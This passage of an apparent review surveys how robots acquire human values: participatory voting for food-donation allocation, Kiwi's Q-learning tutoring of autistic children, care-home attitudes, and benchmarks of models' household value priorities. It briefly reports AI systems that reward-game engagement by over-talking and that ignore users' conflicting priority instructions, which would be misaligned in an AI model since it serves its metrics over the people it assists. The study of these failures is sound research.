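Over a year, 23 participants helped to design a new system: three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (one of them a couple who took part together) and six donors. They started with pairwise comparisons, each answering 40 to 50 questions about which of two invented organisations should get a donation. The organisations differed in travel time, size, local poverty and income, access to fresh food, and how much they had received lately.

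A volunteer's choices show how much weight she gives each factor. Suppose she has to choose between a pantry 10 minutes away, where 15% of local people are poor, and one 25 minutes away, where 40% are. If she picks the second, then 25 extra percentage points of poverty are worth at least 15 minutes' driving to her. If she switches to the first when the second is 45 minutes away, they are worth less than 35 minutes. Further comparisons narrow the range and bring in the other factors. The program looks for a set of weights under which the option she picks usually scores higher, allowing for the fact that people don't always give the same answer to the same question.

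Participants could also write a rule themselves by giving points to each factor. Fifteen did so, then compared their written model with the one learned from their judgments. For 14 of them, Lee and colleagues tested both models on 50 new comparisons. On average, the learned models predicted 83% of a person's choices and the written ones 78%. Ten of the 15 preferred the learned model.

People's stated priorities could depend on how the researchers asked. When one staff member wrote a rule, she favoured poor areas, but when she compared pairs, she thought about daily operations and gave more importance to travel time. She chose the model learned from her comparisons because it was closer to what mattered in practice. Someone from a recipient organisation chose his written model, even though it predicted 76% of his answers and the learned one predicted 90%. He thought the comparisons recorded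 his habits, and that policy should follow from principles instead.

### How the models vote

When a donation comes in, each participant's model ranks all the organisations that could take it. The system combines the rankings with the Borda count, a voting method that gives each option points based on its position. With three options, first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and third place 0.

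Suppose a donation could go to a pantry nearby, a shelter further off, or an after-school programme on the far side of town in the poorest area. To keep the example short, leave out the donors and let each of the other groups vote as a block:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Pantry | Shelter | Programme |
| Recipient organisations | Programme | Shelter | Pantry |
| Volunteers | Programme | Pantry | Shelter |

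If each group has one vote, the programme gets the food with 0 + 2 + 2 = 4 points, ahead of the pantry with 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 and the shelter with 1 + 1 + 0 = 2.

But the groups did not have equal votes. All but one of the participants thought that a group's influence should depend on its role, and their answers averaged 46% for staff, 24% for recipient organisations, 19% for volunteers and 11% for donors. If each group gets one vote per percentage point, the pantry scores 2 × 46 + 0 × 24 + 1 × 19 = 111 points, the programme 0 × 46 + 2 × 24 + 2 × 19 = 86 and the shelter 46 + 24 = 70. The food now goes to the pantry, although two of the three groups put the programme first.

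The real system divided each group's votes equally among its members' models, so a group's votes could be split. Three employees still had nearly half the votes. The participants, including the donors, had good reasons for giving them this share, since the staff knew the whole operation. So the most important weights in the system were again numbers that people chose, although this time those people were the ones affected.

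The system shows a dispatcher the top twelve organisations, how each group ranked them, and which factors counted in their favour. The dispatcher makes the final decision, which almost all the participants welcomed. One employee pointed out that a computer won't know who loves peaches and makes peach pies.

### Fairer on paper, and fairer to those who took part

Lee and colleagues ran the system on 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with those the dispatchers had made:

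| Measure | Dispatchers | Models' vote |
|---|---|---|
| Share of donations going to the half of organisations that received least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Inequality (Gini index: 0 is perfectly equal, 100 means one organisation gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in recipients' areas | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

Drives became slightly shorter, although the charity had worried that a fairer distribution would make them longer. The dispatchers had apparently been favouring organisations they remembered, which were not always close, so there was room to improve both fairness and driving distance.

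These results come from a simulation that accounted for opening hours and the kinds of food each organisation accepts, but couldn't show whether a volunteer would have turned up. It also doesn't show that participation caused the improvement, because the only other comparison was with choosing recipients at random. An engineer's simple formula that gave points for short distances and poor areas might have done as well.

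The case for participation therefore depends more on how people saw the system. In interviews, all the participants said that involving several groups made the system and the charity seem fairer and more trustworthy. Eight became more sympathetic to the charity, some because they had found the decisions hard. But the participants had chosen to join the study and stayed with it for months. Lee and colleagues had no comparison group and didn't ask volunteers or organisations that had taken no part.

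Openness also reduced one volunteer's trust in the charity. She saw that the staff gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food, which mattered most to her, though she still considered the system fair. The staff had assumed that volunteers cared mainly about short drives, but learned from the models that some gave just as much weight to need. One employee suspected that the charity had been hearing mostly from the people who complained. A robot that learns from complaints could easily misjudge people's values in the same way.

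The people who eat the food had the most at stake, but they had no models of their own. Lee and colleagues give practical reasons for this. These people generally know little about how the food reaches them, and the charity had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke on their behalf.

### When the community keeps correcting the algorithm

A third project asked for people's judgments more than once. *Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2018) adapted value-sensitive design to algorithms in five steps: understand the stakeholders, build prototypes, agree with the community on how to work together, deploy and refine the algorithm, and evaluate whether people accept it, whether it is accurate, and how it affects the community.

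The researchers used the method to recommend new members to WikiProjects, groups of volunteers who improve Wikipedia's articles on a topic such as medicine or military history. The project organisers rejected fully automatic invitations. One objected that nobody should "coldly spam invites by algorithm". The researchers therefore dropped that option, much as in dams and flows. Their tool suggested people and gave reasons, and the organisers decided whom to invite.

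Over six months, the organisers commented on four batches of recommendations. After the first batch, they pointed out that some of the recommended editors were vandals or had been blocked. The researchers added a filter, rewrote the explanations and withdrew two of the four matching methods, which had confused people. After the second batch, the researchers raised the standard for a match and brought back one of the withdrawn methods with a better explanation. Few projects in the reviews of value-sensitive design report this much revision.

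Sixteen organisers used the tool and sent 100 invitations from 385 recommendations. Most newcomers soon lose interest in a topic, but experienced newcomers who received an invitation lost less interest. Their edits on the project's articles fell by 19% over the observation period, compared with 62% for similar editors who heard from nobody. Part of the difference may exist because the organisers picked the most promising people. Invitations made no detectable difference to inexperienced newcomers, one of whom couldn't find the project page.

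The organisers had said they preferred experienced editors, whereas Wikipedia as a whole needs to keep beginners. A vote among the organisers would probably have gone against the beginners. Zhu and colleagues ranked the two groups separately, and organisers then invited 32% of the beginners they rated and 34% of the others. The researchers protected the beginners' interests without consulting them, relying instead on earlier studies of what beginners want.

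### People who want a third option

All three systems predate the general-purpose AI models that can now control robots, but designers still have to decide whom to ask, and how. For *Public Perspectives on Robot Intervention*, Mital, Gnisa and colleagues (2026) put up four posters in a busy public place in Karlsruhe, Germany, each showing a robot with two possible actions. In one, a child runs into the road, and the robot can stop the child or tell the parents. In another, hospital resources are scarce during a pandemic, and the robot can decide which of two patients to treat first or wait for a doctor. Passers-by picked an action and wrote its possible consequences on a note of the matching colour.

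They left 65 notes, but so many people ignored the colours that the researchers couldn't count the votes. In their notes, many wanted the robot to stop the child at once. When two children were fighting at school, the robot could either separate them or call a teacher, but some people suggested watching first or giving a verbal warning. In the hospital, some wanted the robot to save both patients, and several objected to a robot making such a decision at all.

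A pairwise comparison would have lost most of this. Somebody who wants the robot to speak to the children first still has to pick one of the two options, so the program learns a preference that the person doesn't have. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* uses the example of algorithms that assign students to schools to argue more broadly that collecting and adding up individual preferences can hold back social and distributive justice, and that people need more expressive ways to take part. Notes on a wall are more expressive, but nobody can feed them straight into a robot. They seem most useful earlier, for finding out which options to compare.

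The exhibit was small, and the researchers recorded nothing about who took part. The situations were also imaginary, so people might judge differently with a real robot in front of them.

A company can also write its own guidance. Berlinger et al. (2026) analyse a document that a team at Intuition Robotics drafted for its work on a companion robot for older people who live alone. The team includes engineers, data scientists, and behavioural and social scientists. The team treats the guidance as a living document, which at least makes revision normal, but the people who build the product are also the ones making the judgments.

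### Ethicists or affected people

Ethicists' judgments are more consistent than those of the food charity's participants, partly because GenEth makes ethicists resolve their contradictions. The model learned for one of the charity's volunteers predicted only 56% of her later choices, barely better than chance, although the rule she wrote herself predicted 80%. But a consistent principle can still be wrong about what a resident minds, and some of the participants' inconsistency was useful because it led them to reconsider what they wanted.

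Affected people have the stronger claim to legitimacy, which Lee and colleagues understand as people having good reason to support a decision. GenEth can provide one such reason, since every condition in its principle can be traced to the cases behind it. A resident can follow that reasoning and still object that nobody asked the residents. The food-donation project asked the charity's participants but not the families who ate the food.

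Minority interests need protection whether the judges are ethicists or the people affected. In a Borda count, a group with few votes can lose on every donation, and nothing in the method makes up for it later. Ethicists might notice such a group, or might overlook it as the majority does. The most promising arrangement is probably for experts and affected people to agree first on limits that no vote can override, and for the affected people then to set priorities within them. The separate ranking of Wikipedia's beginners worked somewhat like this, as would a rule that no organisation goes more than a month without a donation.

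Both kinds of judgment eventually go out of date. After writing their own rules, 13 of the charity's participants answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain their learned models, so views can shift even within a study. Eight of the 23 dropped out early because their schedules or jobs had changed, but the final test still counted their models' votes. If nobody collected judgments again, former volunteers' judgments would continue to determine where current volunteers drive. A GenEth principle has the same weakness because it changes only when an ethicist enters a new case.

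A system could instead update continuously from people's reactions, as some tutoring robots do. In 2019, Lee and colleagues were still planning to put their system into use and let people join or revise their models at any time. Their study therefore could not show whether the rule continued to suit the people who had made it.

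## Adjusting to one user over weeks: tutoring robots in children's homes

Kiwi is a tabletop robot with an animated face. It told autistic children that it was a space explorer who needed their help to get home, and they helped by playing maths games on a tablet. Kiwi adjusted the games' difficulty and how much help it gave as the children played, so nobody had to write a rule for these adjustments or compare pairs of options.

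Caitlyn Clabaugh, Maja Matarić and their colleagues at the University of Southern California put a tutoring robot called Kiwi in the homes of 17 children with autism, aged 3 to 7, for an average of 41 days. *Long-Term Personalization of an In-Home Socially Assistive Robot for Children With Autism* (Clabaugh, Mahajan and colleagues, 2019) is old for robotics research, but it gives an unusually detailed account of what a robot learned about one person and how long that took.

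Families could switch Kiwi on whenever they liked. It offered ten types of game, each at five levels of difficulty. One involved dragging the right number of moon rocks into a box. After a mistake, Kiwi gave a hint, which could be a reminder of the goal or an exact instruction, such as to add two more.

### How Kiwi chose a level

Kiwi used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps an estimate of how good each action is in each situation and corrects the estimate after every try. The basic update is:

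new estimate = old estimate + a × (feedback − old estimate)

The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how far one piece of feedback moves the estimate. Full Q-learning also counts the rewards an action could lead to later. This matters little for Kiwi's choice of level, because Kiwi picked the next game at random, whatever level it had just used.

For difficulty, the feedback was the level number if the child made five mistakes or fewer, and the negative of that number otherwise. Suppose a is 0.1 and the estimate for level 4 of the moon-rock game starts at 0. The child finishes with three mistakes, so the estimate rises to 0 + 0.1 × (4 − 0) = 0.4. Next time the child makes six mistakes, so the estimate falls to 0.4 + 0.1 × (−4 − 0.4) = −0.04. Over time, Kiwi comes to favour the level with the highest estimate.

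This reward function contains a judgment about what is good for children. A child who always manages level 2 earns Kiwi 2 points a game. If the same child fails level 5 one time in four, level 5 earns an average of 0.75 × 5 − 0.25 × 5 = 2.5 points, so the reward function favours the game that the child sometimes fails. The designers based this on educational theories about the right amount of challenge, and many teachers would agree with them, but a child who can't bear failing might not.

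The reward for hints encoded the value of independence in a small way, by favouring the least help that still let the child finish within five mistakes. It also avoided penalising requests for help too heavily.

### Seven encounters to get halfway

An estimate that moves in small steps lags behind a person who changes. Imagine a robot that learns how long to wait before offering a hint. A girl used to want one after 10 seconds, but she has improved and now wants 30 seconds to try by herself. With a = 0.1, and feedback that reports her wish perfectly, the estimate moves as follows:

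1. After one encounter it is 10 + 0.1 × (30 − 10) = 12 seconds.
2. After two it is 12 + 0.1 × (30 − 12) = 13.8 seconds.
3. It continues through 15.4, 16.9, 18.2 and 19.4, and reaches 20.4 seconds after the seventh.

The robot passes the halfway point at the seventh encounter, because each encounter leaves 90% of the remaining gap and 0.9⁷ is about 0.48. It takes 22 encounters to close 90% of the original gap. If the girl's preference keeps moving by the same amount each time, the robot stays about nine encounters behind.

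Increasing a shortens the lag. With a = 0.5, the robot gets halfway after one encounter, but it also moves halfway towards whatever she seems to want on a day when she is tired or has a cold.

Kiwi had to learn 50 separate estimates, one for each level of each game, and a try at level 4 did not directly change its estimate for level 3. Clabaugh and colleagues started it off with data from 31 typically developing preschoolers. Even so, the difficulty setting needed more than 100 games before it began to settle. That was about ten sessions, and the average child completed 14, so Kiwi was still searching for the right level for much of its stay. The hints settled faster, within 25 to 50 mistakes and requests for help.

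The lag may have been worse for some children than for others. Among the seven whose video was good enough to analyse, those who needed easier games were less engaged. Clabaugh and colleagues suspect that these children had to play many games that were too hard before Kiwi adjusted. With seven children this is only a hypothesis, but it is consistent with the lag.

### Better at maths, but why?

Sixteen children took a standard maths test before and after Kiwi's stay. On average they gained about 7 points on each of the test's two parts, roughly half a standard deviation. The seven children on video were engaged 65% of the time. Their engagement did not change significantly over the weeks, which is a good result for a robot that has been in the house for a month.

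The study did not compare the robot with one that didn't adapt. Clabaugh and colleagues explain that autistic children differ so much that researchers usually compare each child with his or her own earlier scores. This accounts for differences between children, but not for other influences during the six weeks. All the children were receiving full-time education and therapy, and they took much the same test twice. They also played a lot of maths games, which might have helped at any sensible level of difficulty.

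Children gained whether or not Kiwi had settled on a difficulty level for them, which counts slightly against adaptation as the cause. A teacher who set the difficulty once, on the first day, might have achieved as much. Clabaugh and colleagues cite an earlier robot whose learned strategy did no better than choosing supportive responses at random, though it had learned from only 15 minutes of interaction.

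Families mostly thought Kiwi adapted. Four children whose two settings had stabilised gave it an average of 6.25 out of 7 for adaptiveness. The lowest rating came from a seven-year-old who found even the hardest level too easy. More learning by the robot wouldn't have helped, because the designers had created no level above five.

Pakkar, Clabaugh and colleagues (2020) report more mixed results from eight children in six homes in *Designing a Socially Assistive Robot for Long-Term In-Home Use*. One child was scared of the robot, Kiwi, and said "No Kiwi", so the parents covered it up. Another had to be talked into playing, and one family worried that their child was avoiding the hard problems. These parents wanted something from Kiwi that their children didn't want, at least at the time.

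### When one person gives most of the feedback

The update rule cannot detect that two people disagree. Suppose the girl still wants 30 seconds to herself, but her father wants the hint after 10 to avoid a tantrum. If he gives 80% of the feedback and she gives 20%, the estimate fluctuates around the weighted average, 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14 seconds. With equal amounts of feedback, the average would be 20. Changing a affects how quickly the estimate reaches the average and how much it fluctuates, but not the average itself.

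A compromise of 14 seconds might be tolerable, but some choices don't allow a compromise, such as whether the robot cheers aloud after a correct answer. If the father rates cheering +1 and the girl rates it −1, the estimate settles around 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Because the estimate is above zero, the robot cheers every time and her ratings have no effect on what it does.

The timing of ratings also matters because, with a = 0.1, the latest seven carry slightly more than half the total weight. If a father rates the whole week's sessions on Sunday evening, the robot will behave largely as he likes on Monday.

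Participants at the food charity discussed how many votes each group should have, but a home tutoring robot is influenced most by whoever reacts most often, which in many families will be the adult with the app. A designer could keep a separate estimate for each person and combine them using weights the family has agreed on. But the robot would then have to recognise who is giving the feedback, probably by face or voice, which would reduce the family's privacy.

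### Ratings, corrections and attention

Kiwi learned from the child's mistakes and requests for help, which show whether a game is too hard but not whether the child wants to play it. Other robots learn from ratings, corrections or signs of attention, each of which also gives incomplete information.

Ratings can show that users were pleased without showing why. Families who used Kiwi gave it very similar scores for usefulness and adaptiveness. Clabaugh and colleagues infer that adapting made the robot useful, but both scores may reflect how much the families liked it. Ratings also leave out anyone who isn't asked, such as a brother trying to do his homework in the same room.

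Corrections are more specific. If the girl says "not yet" when a hint begins, her correction identifies which action was wrong and roughly when. It doesn't show whether she wanted 5 more seconds or 50, and the robot can't treat silence as approval, because people stop correcting a machine that ignores them. "No Kiwi" is about as clear as a correction can be, but a robot that learns only from games would record it as a day without games.

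Signs of attention require no deliberate feedback from anyone. USC Viterbi's *Socially Assistive Robot Helps Children with Autism Learn* (2020) reports that the robot could have detected with 90% accuracy whether the seven filmed children were engaged. But accurate detection doesn't show why a child is paying attention. Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Personalisation*, point out that gaze, hesitation and distance are highly ambiguous. A child may stare at a robot because it is interesting, alarming or constantly talking.

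In Kiwi's data, children were engaged about 70% of the time if the robot had spoken within the last minute, and less than half the time if it hadn't. A robot rewarded for engagement could therefore learn to talk too much, including to a child who is quietly working out the answer.

### Engaged with the robot, less interested in people

The best recent evidence about engagement comes from *Engagement Is Not Transfer* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial with 40 autistic children aged 5 to 9. When the trial began, each child had already had a Qrobot (a small talking penguin sold in China) for up to three months. For the next eight weeks, half of the children kept the robot and half had it put away. Those who kept it rated its ease of use at 98 out of 100, and most used it daily or almost daily.

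| Average score, start → end | Kept the robot | Robot put away |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, reported by parent or guardian | 37.8 → 32.6 | 40.4 → 40.2 |
| Anxiety and depression, reported by child | 64.0 → 40.2 | 69.2 → 68.8 |
| Social motivation, reported by parent or guardian | 35.1 → 30.2 | 32.8 → 41.2 |
| Reading emotions from eyes, out of 28 | 13.8 → 13.3 | 13.8 → 16.6 |

Children with the robot became less anxious, while those without it became more interested in other people and better at reading their emotions. One boy who kept his robot could answer its questions about feelings correctly but looked confused when his little sister cried. A girl whose robot was in storage covered her mother with a blanket and told her to rest.

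The result needs some caution because parents knew which group they were in and may have been looking for improvement once the robot had gone. Children in the group without the robot had also had their diagnosis for about six months longer, though adjusting for this changed little. Of the 18 families that put the robot away and stayed in the trial, 11 spent more time on shared activities such as reading, so some of the benefit may have come from the parents. The eye test, which pointed in the same direction, is harder to dismiss because researchers scored it.

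Qrobot is an ordinary consumer product, and the trial didn't test adaptation, but it shows why it is risky for an adaptive robot to maximise engagement. Meng and colleagues suggest that a robot's predictability, which makes it comforting, also gives a child less practice with people, who are less predictable. If so, a robot that learned to be more comforting each week could make the problem worse while its engagement scores improved.

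Parents and children could also reasonably want different things here. The children's reports gave a reason to keep the robot, while the parents' reports on sociability gave a reason to put it away. Some of the children were too young to give very reliable answers, and researchers had to read the questions aloud to most of them. Still, a child who retreats to a corner with a robot when guests arrive, as one did, may be getting the relief the child wants. Designers can't determine from the child's attention or the parent's rating how much that relief should count against learning to greet the guests.

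Independence can suffer in a similar way. Suppose the hint robot learns the father's 10 seconds. The girl finishes more games, gets upset less and keeps her eyes on the screen, so all the robot's measures improve. But without the robot, she may now give up sooner than she used to. Andriella and colleagues argue that robots have difficulty detecting a loss of autonomy because doing things for people tends to look like success on measures of engagement or efficiency. Researchers have to measure confidence and retained skill separately.

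The robot's data can also reinforce its mistake. Because the robot always steps in after 10 seconds, the girl never gets the chance to solve a problem in 25, and the robot never sees that she could. It would see this if it occasionally waited longer. Andriella and colleagues also recommend that robots discard or discount old information about a user. The update rule does this automatically, but only for behaviour that the robot continues to try.

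### Home and care robots since 2025

Few studies compare a robot that changes its behaviour with one that doesn't. In 2025, *Social robots as conversational catalysts* did so with robots that joined parents and children reading together at home. Robots that switched strategies helped families who weren't native English speakers, while robots that kept to one strategy helped native speakers, so more flexible behaviour doesn't suit everyone. But a robot can switch strategies without learning anything from the family, so the comparison is better evidence about the effects of variety than about the effects of feedback.

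Other recent deployments show robots can run in ordinary homes, though rarely for long. *A Deployable Architecture for Robot-Mediated Tasks (DART)* (2026) describes six weeks with a robot that guides people through cognitive behavioural therapy exercises. In *ELLA* (2026), a storytelling robot spent eight days with each of ten children. With a = 0.1 and one encounter a day, eight days is barely enough to get halfway to a changed preference, and well short of the time Kiwi needed.

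There is even less evidence on learning robots for older adults. *From Long-Term HRI to Dementia Care* (Valentine, Šabanović and colleagues, 2026) reviewed long-term studies and found that most of the robots adapted very little and kept no model of the user. One home robot, Jibo, stayed with older people for up to a year without adapting, and they used it less over time. *A field study to explore user experiences with socially assistive robots* (Hofstede, Ipakchian Askari and colleagues, 2025) calls for more interactivity and personalisation.

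One exception is a six-month pilot in which a robot adjusted its personality and the difficulty of its tasks for people with dementia from one session to the next. But Valentine and colleagues found no published system that keeps adjusting as a person's dementia progresses. Dementia is a hard case for the update rule because the person may keep changing for years at an uneven rate. If a robot visits once a week and is nine encounters behind, it treats the person as they were two months ago.

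Decline also complicates evaluation, because a resident's test scores may fall even if the robot is doing everything right. Valentine and colleagues therefore suggest measuring how fast a person declines, how much autonomy they keep, and whether the robot's adjustments match what a clinician would recommend. Personalising the robot is reasonable to try, since they cite evidence from outside robotics that personalised cognitive training works better than generic training for people with mild cognitive impairment.

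### Who may change the robot

Several newer systems leave important choices to adults instead of inferring them from reactions. Parents chose the four words that ELLA would teach, and the research team checked every story before the robot told it. In *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026), families could open the spreadsheet of their robot's settings throughout its week-long stay. The robot in *An Edge–Host–Cloud Architecture* (Zhao, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) talks with people with dementia about their memories, using life stories and photographs that relatives and caregivers supply through a website.

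Andriella and colleagues distinguish customisation, the changes a user makes deliberately, from personalisation, the changes a robot makes after inferring something about a particular person. Customisation is easier to check, because somebody decided on the change and can usually say why. But it takes time and confidence, which not every family has, and it leaves open who should decide. For example, a daughter might give the robot a story about her father's first marriage that he would rather not discuss with it.

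Boudouraki, Waheed and colleagues (2025) ran a UK workshop, reported in *Responsible and adaptive robots in care home settings*, to find out what people would accept from adaptive robots in care homes. The participants were four older members of the public, with an average age of 70, and four professionals with experience of research in care homes. They tried out sensors such as brain-activity headsets and a smartwatch, saw four robots, and then discussed how a care home might use them.

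Both groups wanted to know whether a robot could tell people apart and suit their individual preferences. Neither wanted robots to replace the social side of care. The professionals preferred robots to work "backstage", for example carrying bedsheets, and said serving food is a chance to check how a resident is doing. Both groups also doubted that physiological data could show how somebody feels, or that staff or robots would interpret it correctly, which is a serious objection to a robot that adapts to a resident's heart rate.

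The public group wanted data to be collected only with consent, and questioned whether it was ethical to collect it from residents who couldn't consent. The professionals firmly rejected any use of data about their own stress, even to share out work more efficiently. They didn't trust managers, who they thought understood little about care and would use the data to cut costs. They also wondered who would be responsible for managing the robots, since owners and managers are legally liable when something goes wrong but often have no background in care.

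Neither group discussed who should approve a change in a robot's behaviour or how anyone would check it afterwards. Boudouraki and colleagues acknowledge that the participants didn't explicitly discuss long-term use. Eight people took part in one workshop, and none was recruited as a care-home resident, so their discussion provides little evidence of what residents would want.

The professionals' concerns rule out some simple answers. Leaving approval to managers would give that power to the people the professionals trusted least. Asking staff to approve every adjustment would add to their work, and the professionals already feared having to supervise and clean the robots. They also thought sensor data would be of little value if staff had to verify it themselves.

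A less demanding arrangement would let the robot make small adjustments within limits agreed by residents and staff, and show them a short weekly list of what had changed. An entry might read "now offers help with the jigsaw after 14 seconds instead of 30", with a button to change it back. A resident could judge that without technical knowledge. The list would also reveal the influence of a relative who gives most of the feedback, since somebody would probably ask why the robot now offers help sooner.

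Even this works only if the resident can understand the list. Valentine and colleagues describe consent in dementia as a problem that changes over time, because a person who agreed to let a robot learn about them may later be unable to understand what it has learned or what it is for. The care home could ask residents early on which adjustments they would accept later and whom they would trust to decide for them. The home would still need someone to notice when a resident who once agreed to the robot's company starts turning away from it.

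## Household robots that take their values from general-purpose AI models

Kiwi needed more than 100 games before it began to settle on the right difficulty for one child. A household would probably return a robot that learned every house rule this slowly. Developers therefore want robots to arrive with some idea of what people find acceptable, and they increasingly get this from general-purpose AI models, which learn from huge collections of text and images. A robot built this way comes with values that nobody in the home chose, and residents who disagree with them have to tell it what they want instead.

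### Rating a robot's manners

An earlier approach was to crowdsource judgements of robot behaviour. In *Mind Your Manners!*, Tjomsland, Kalkan and Gunes (2022) generated 1,000 scenes of a simulated living room with a robot and varying numbers of people, children and pets. For each scene, 15 online raters scored robot actions from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). The resulting dataset, MANNERS-DB, covers 16 actions. Raters preferred the robot to vacuum far from people and to start conversations close to them.

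The researchers trained a neural network to predict the scores. When they trained it on all the actions at once, its typical error was 0.46 points. But a household robot keeps encountering new situations, so they also tried continual learning, in which the network learned one action after another in 16 stages. The error rose to 0.97 points because of forgetting. A network stores everything it has learned in the same set of internal numbers, so training it on mopping can overwrite what it learned about vacuuming.

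A second network stored an uncertainty estimate for each of these numbers and made smaller changes to those with lower uncertainty. A number with an uncertainty of 0.1 moved a fifth as far as one with an uncertainty of 0.5. This network's error rose only from 0.48 to 0.63. Some of the increase may not be due to forgetting, because both networks had far fewer examples of each action in the 16-stage version.

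Both networks predict a single score, which can hide disagreement. Suppose the 15 raters give vacuuming during a visit an average of 3. If they all gave it a 3, the robot can go ahead without upsetting anyone much. If seven gave it a 1, seven a 5 and one a 3, the robot should ask first. Tjomsland and colleagues had their networks estimate the disagreement as well. They thought their raters agreed too much to test this properly, so they overwrote the answers for seven actions, half with 1s and half with 5s, and one network detected the difference. It is unclear how well this would work on the milder disagreements of a real household. *Mind the Context* (2026) extends continual learning to both home and office scenes, but averages the ratings of each scene before training, which removes the disagreement from the training data.

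### From a camera image to an action

A vision-language model takes in images and text and produces text. In July 2026 Google DeepMind released one for robots, called Gemini Robotics ER 2. Based on the descriptions by Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, and by Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, it controls a robot roughly like this:

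1. A developer gives the model written instructions and a list of tools it can use, such as a navigation program or a web search.
2. The model receives video from the robot's cameras, along with whatever people say to it.
3. It works out the steps of the task and calls a tool for the next one, for example "put the watering can into the green bin".
4. A second model, which DeepMind calls a vision-language-action model, turns that step into movements of the robot's joints.
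5. The first model watches the video to judge whether the step has succeeded, then repeats it or moves on.

Values enter these steps through training, written principles and what the user says, rather than through a number like the penalty of 50 at the crosswalk or the weight of 11 in the hospital corridor. In training, the model picks up habits and opinions from its data, and afterwards whatever its makers reward. A developer puts the written principles in front of every request. The user might say, for example, "stay out of the bedroom".

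Residents can read written principles and change their own instructions, but they can't inspect what the model learned in training. When a company replaces its model with a new version, the robot may interpret the same house rules differently, even if the residents have changed nothing.

### Mop the floor or comfort the woman?

*Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) presents a benchmark of situations in which a household robot must choose between conflicting values. It tests which values models put first and whether a user can change those priorities. In one example, water has spilled in a hallway and a crying woman is crouching against the wall. The robot could mop up before somebody slips, or it could ask the woman whether she would like it to sit with her.

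They produced the scenes as follows:

1. They took the details of a real respondent to the World Values Survey, such as a married woman of 53 in a Libyan city, and added a room and a time of day.
2. A language model wrote a scene in which a robot has to make a decision, and listed the people affected.
3. It wrote 17 possible actions, each starting from a different value. The values came from the HRI Value Compass and an older list of household norms.
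4. It wrote how each affected person might react to each action, in the first person. From these reactions, a language model extracted the value that the action put first. For sitting with the woman, this was "emotional support for the woman in acute distress".
5. An image generator drew what the robot would see.

AI and one of the researchers, who spent about 30 hours looking at pictures, filtered the original 16,000 scenes down to 8,707. These scenes have 59,612 actions, about seven each.

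Han and colleagues then gave the scenes to ten vision-language models used in robotics and asked each for the most appropriate action. They repeated every question five times with the actions in a different order, because an option's position in the list can affect a model's answer.

To turn these choices into a ranking of values, they used the Bradley-Terry score. Each value gets a positive number w, its worth, and the chance that value i wins against value j is

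P(i beats j) = wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ)

Suppose the hallway scene has a third option, leaving the woman alone for a while, which puts privacy first:

1. A model that chooses to mop has preferred safety to consideration and safety to privacy, so one choice counts as two comparisons.
2. Over many scenes, safety beats privacy 80% of the time. Safety's worth must then be four times that of privacy, since 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8.
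3. If consideration has a worth of 2, safety should beat it 4 / (4 + 2) = 67% of the time, and it should beat privacy equally often.
4. The reported score is the natural logarithm of the worth, minus the average over all values. The logarithms of 4, 2 and 1 are 1.39, 0.69 and 0, with an average of 0.69. Safety therefore scores about +0.7, consideration 0 and privacy −0.7.

In the actual results, safety and accommodation (fitting in with what people are doing) scored high across the models, but privacy and the safeguarding of sensitive information scored low. Han and colleagues find this concerning because other studies have found that privacy affects whether people are willing to have a robot at home.

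The ranking is hard to interpret because no people made the same choices for comparison. Residents might also choose to mop the floor first. The language models that wrote the options may also have produced weak privacy options, and the Bradley-Terry score can't distinguish a model that gives privacy little weight from one that is repeatedly offered poor ways to protect it. Still, a family that cares a lot about privacy would be unwise to assume that its robot will give privacy the same priority.

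### When the user asks for something else

That family could tell the robot to put privacy first. Han and colleagues tested this kind of instruction by naming a value and checking whether models chose an action that served it. Models did so 65% to 80% of the time when the value matched their usual choice, but only 13% to 25% of the time (about 20% on average) when it conflicted with that choice.

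Picking an action at random would have succeeded about 20% of the time, so the models did no better than chance. But a model that always repeated its usual choice would never have succeeded. The instruction may therefore have changed some choices without directing them to the right action, or the models may have been inconsistent.

Han and colleagues give two causes. A model may fail to identify which action serves which value. If it doesn't connect leaving the woman alone with protecting her privacy, an instruction to protect privacy won't help. A model may also identify the right action and still choose its usual one. To separate these causes, the researchers asked the models which value each action served. The models chose the right action more often in cases where they had identified the values correctly, but still only 16% to 29% of the time. Failure to identify the value therefore explains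 only a small part of the problem.

More specific requests seem to help a little. When the instruction named a detailed value, such as "gentle deference to support elderly independence", success in conflicting cases was 16% to 31%. This suggests that users should describe what they want in a particular situation instead of naming a general value.

Further training helped far more. After Han and colleagues trained one small model on part of the benchmark, its success rate on conflicting cases in unseen scenes rose from 18% to 78%. Training can therefore change the default, although a family can't easily retrain its robot.

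The 80% figure does not necessarily apply to every household robot. Eight of the ten models are small, with between two and eight billion parameters. Han and colleagues left out ChatGPT and the general-purpose Gemini models, and found one of DeepMind's robotics models too expensive to run on the whole benchmark. Larger models may follow such instructions much better. But the result still matters for robots, because they often need small models that can run on board and respond quickly.

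A model could also score 100% on this benchmark and still behave in ways that real families dislike. Language models wrote both the scenes and the reactions to them, so the reactions to a scene in a Libyan hallway didn't come from anyone in Libya. The two researchers who checked a sample of the AI's value labels mostly agreed with them, but they were judging whether each label fitted the invented reactions. The benchmark therefore measures steerability, meaning whether a user can change the robot's priorities, and not agreement with any real community. Steerability is still worth having, because a robot that a household can't steer will fit that household's norms only by chance.

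### Constitutions for robots

Instead of naming one value, a developer can write down a whole set of rules. A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that the developer places at the start of the model's instructions. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, had AI models write most of the constitutions they tested, starting from pictures of real homes and offices:

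1. A model suggests a change that would make a picture risky, such as putting a chainsaw on the table, and an image generator makes the change.
2. The model imagines contexts for the new picture, then writes good and bad instructions for each. Cutting off a table leg with the chainsaw is fine for a demolition robot but not for a butler clearing the dining table.
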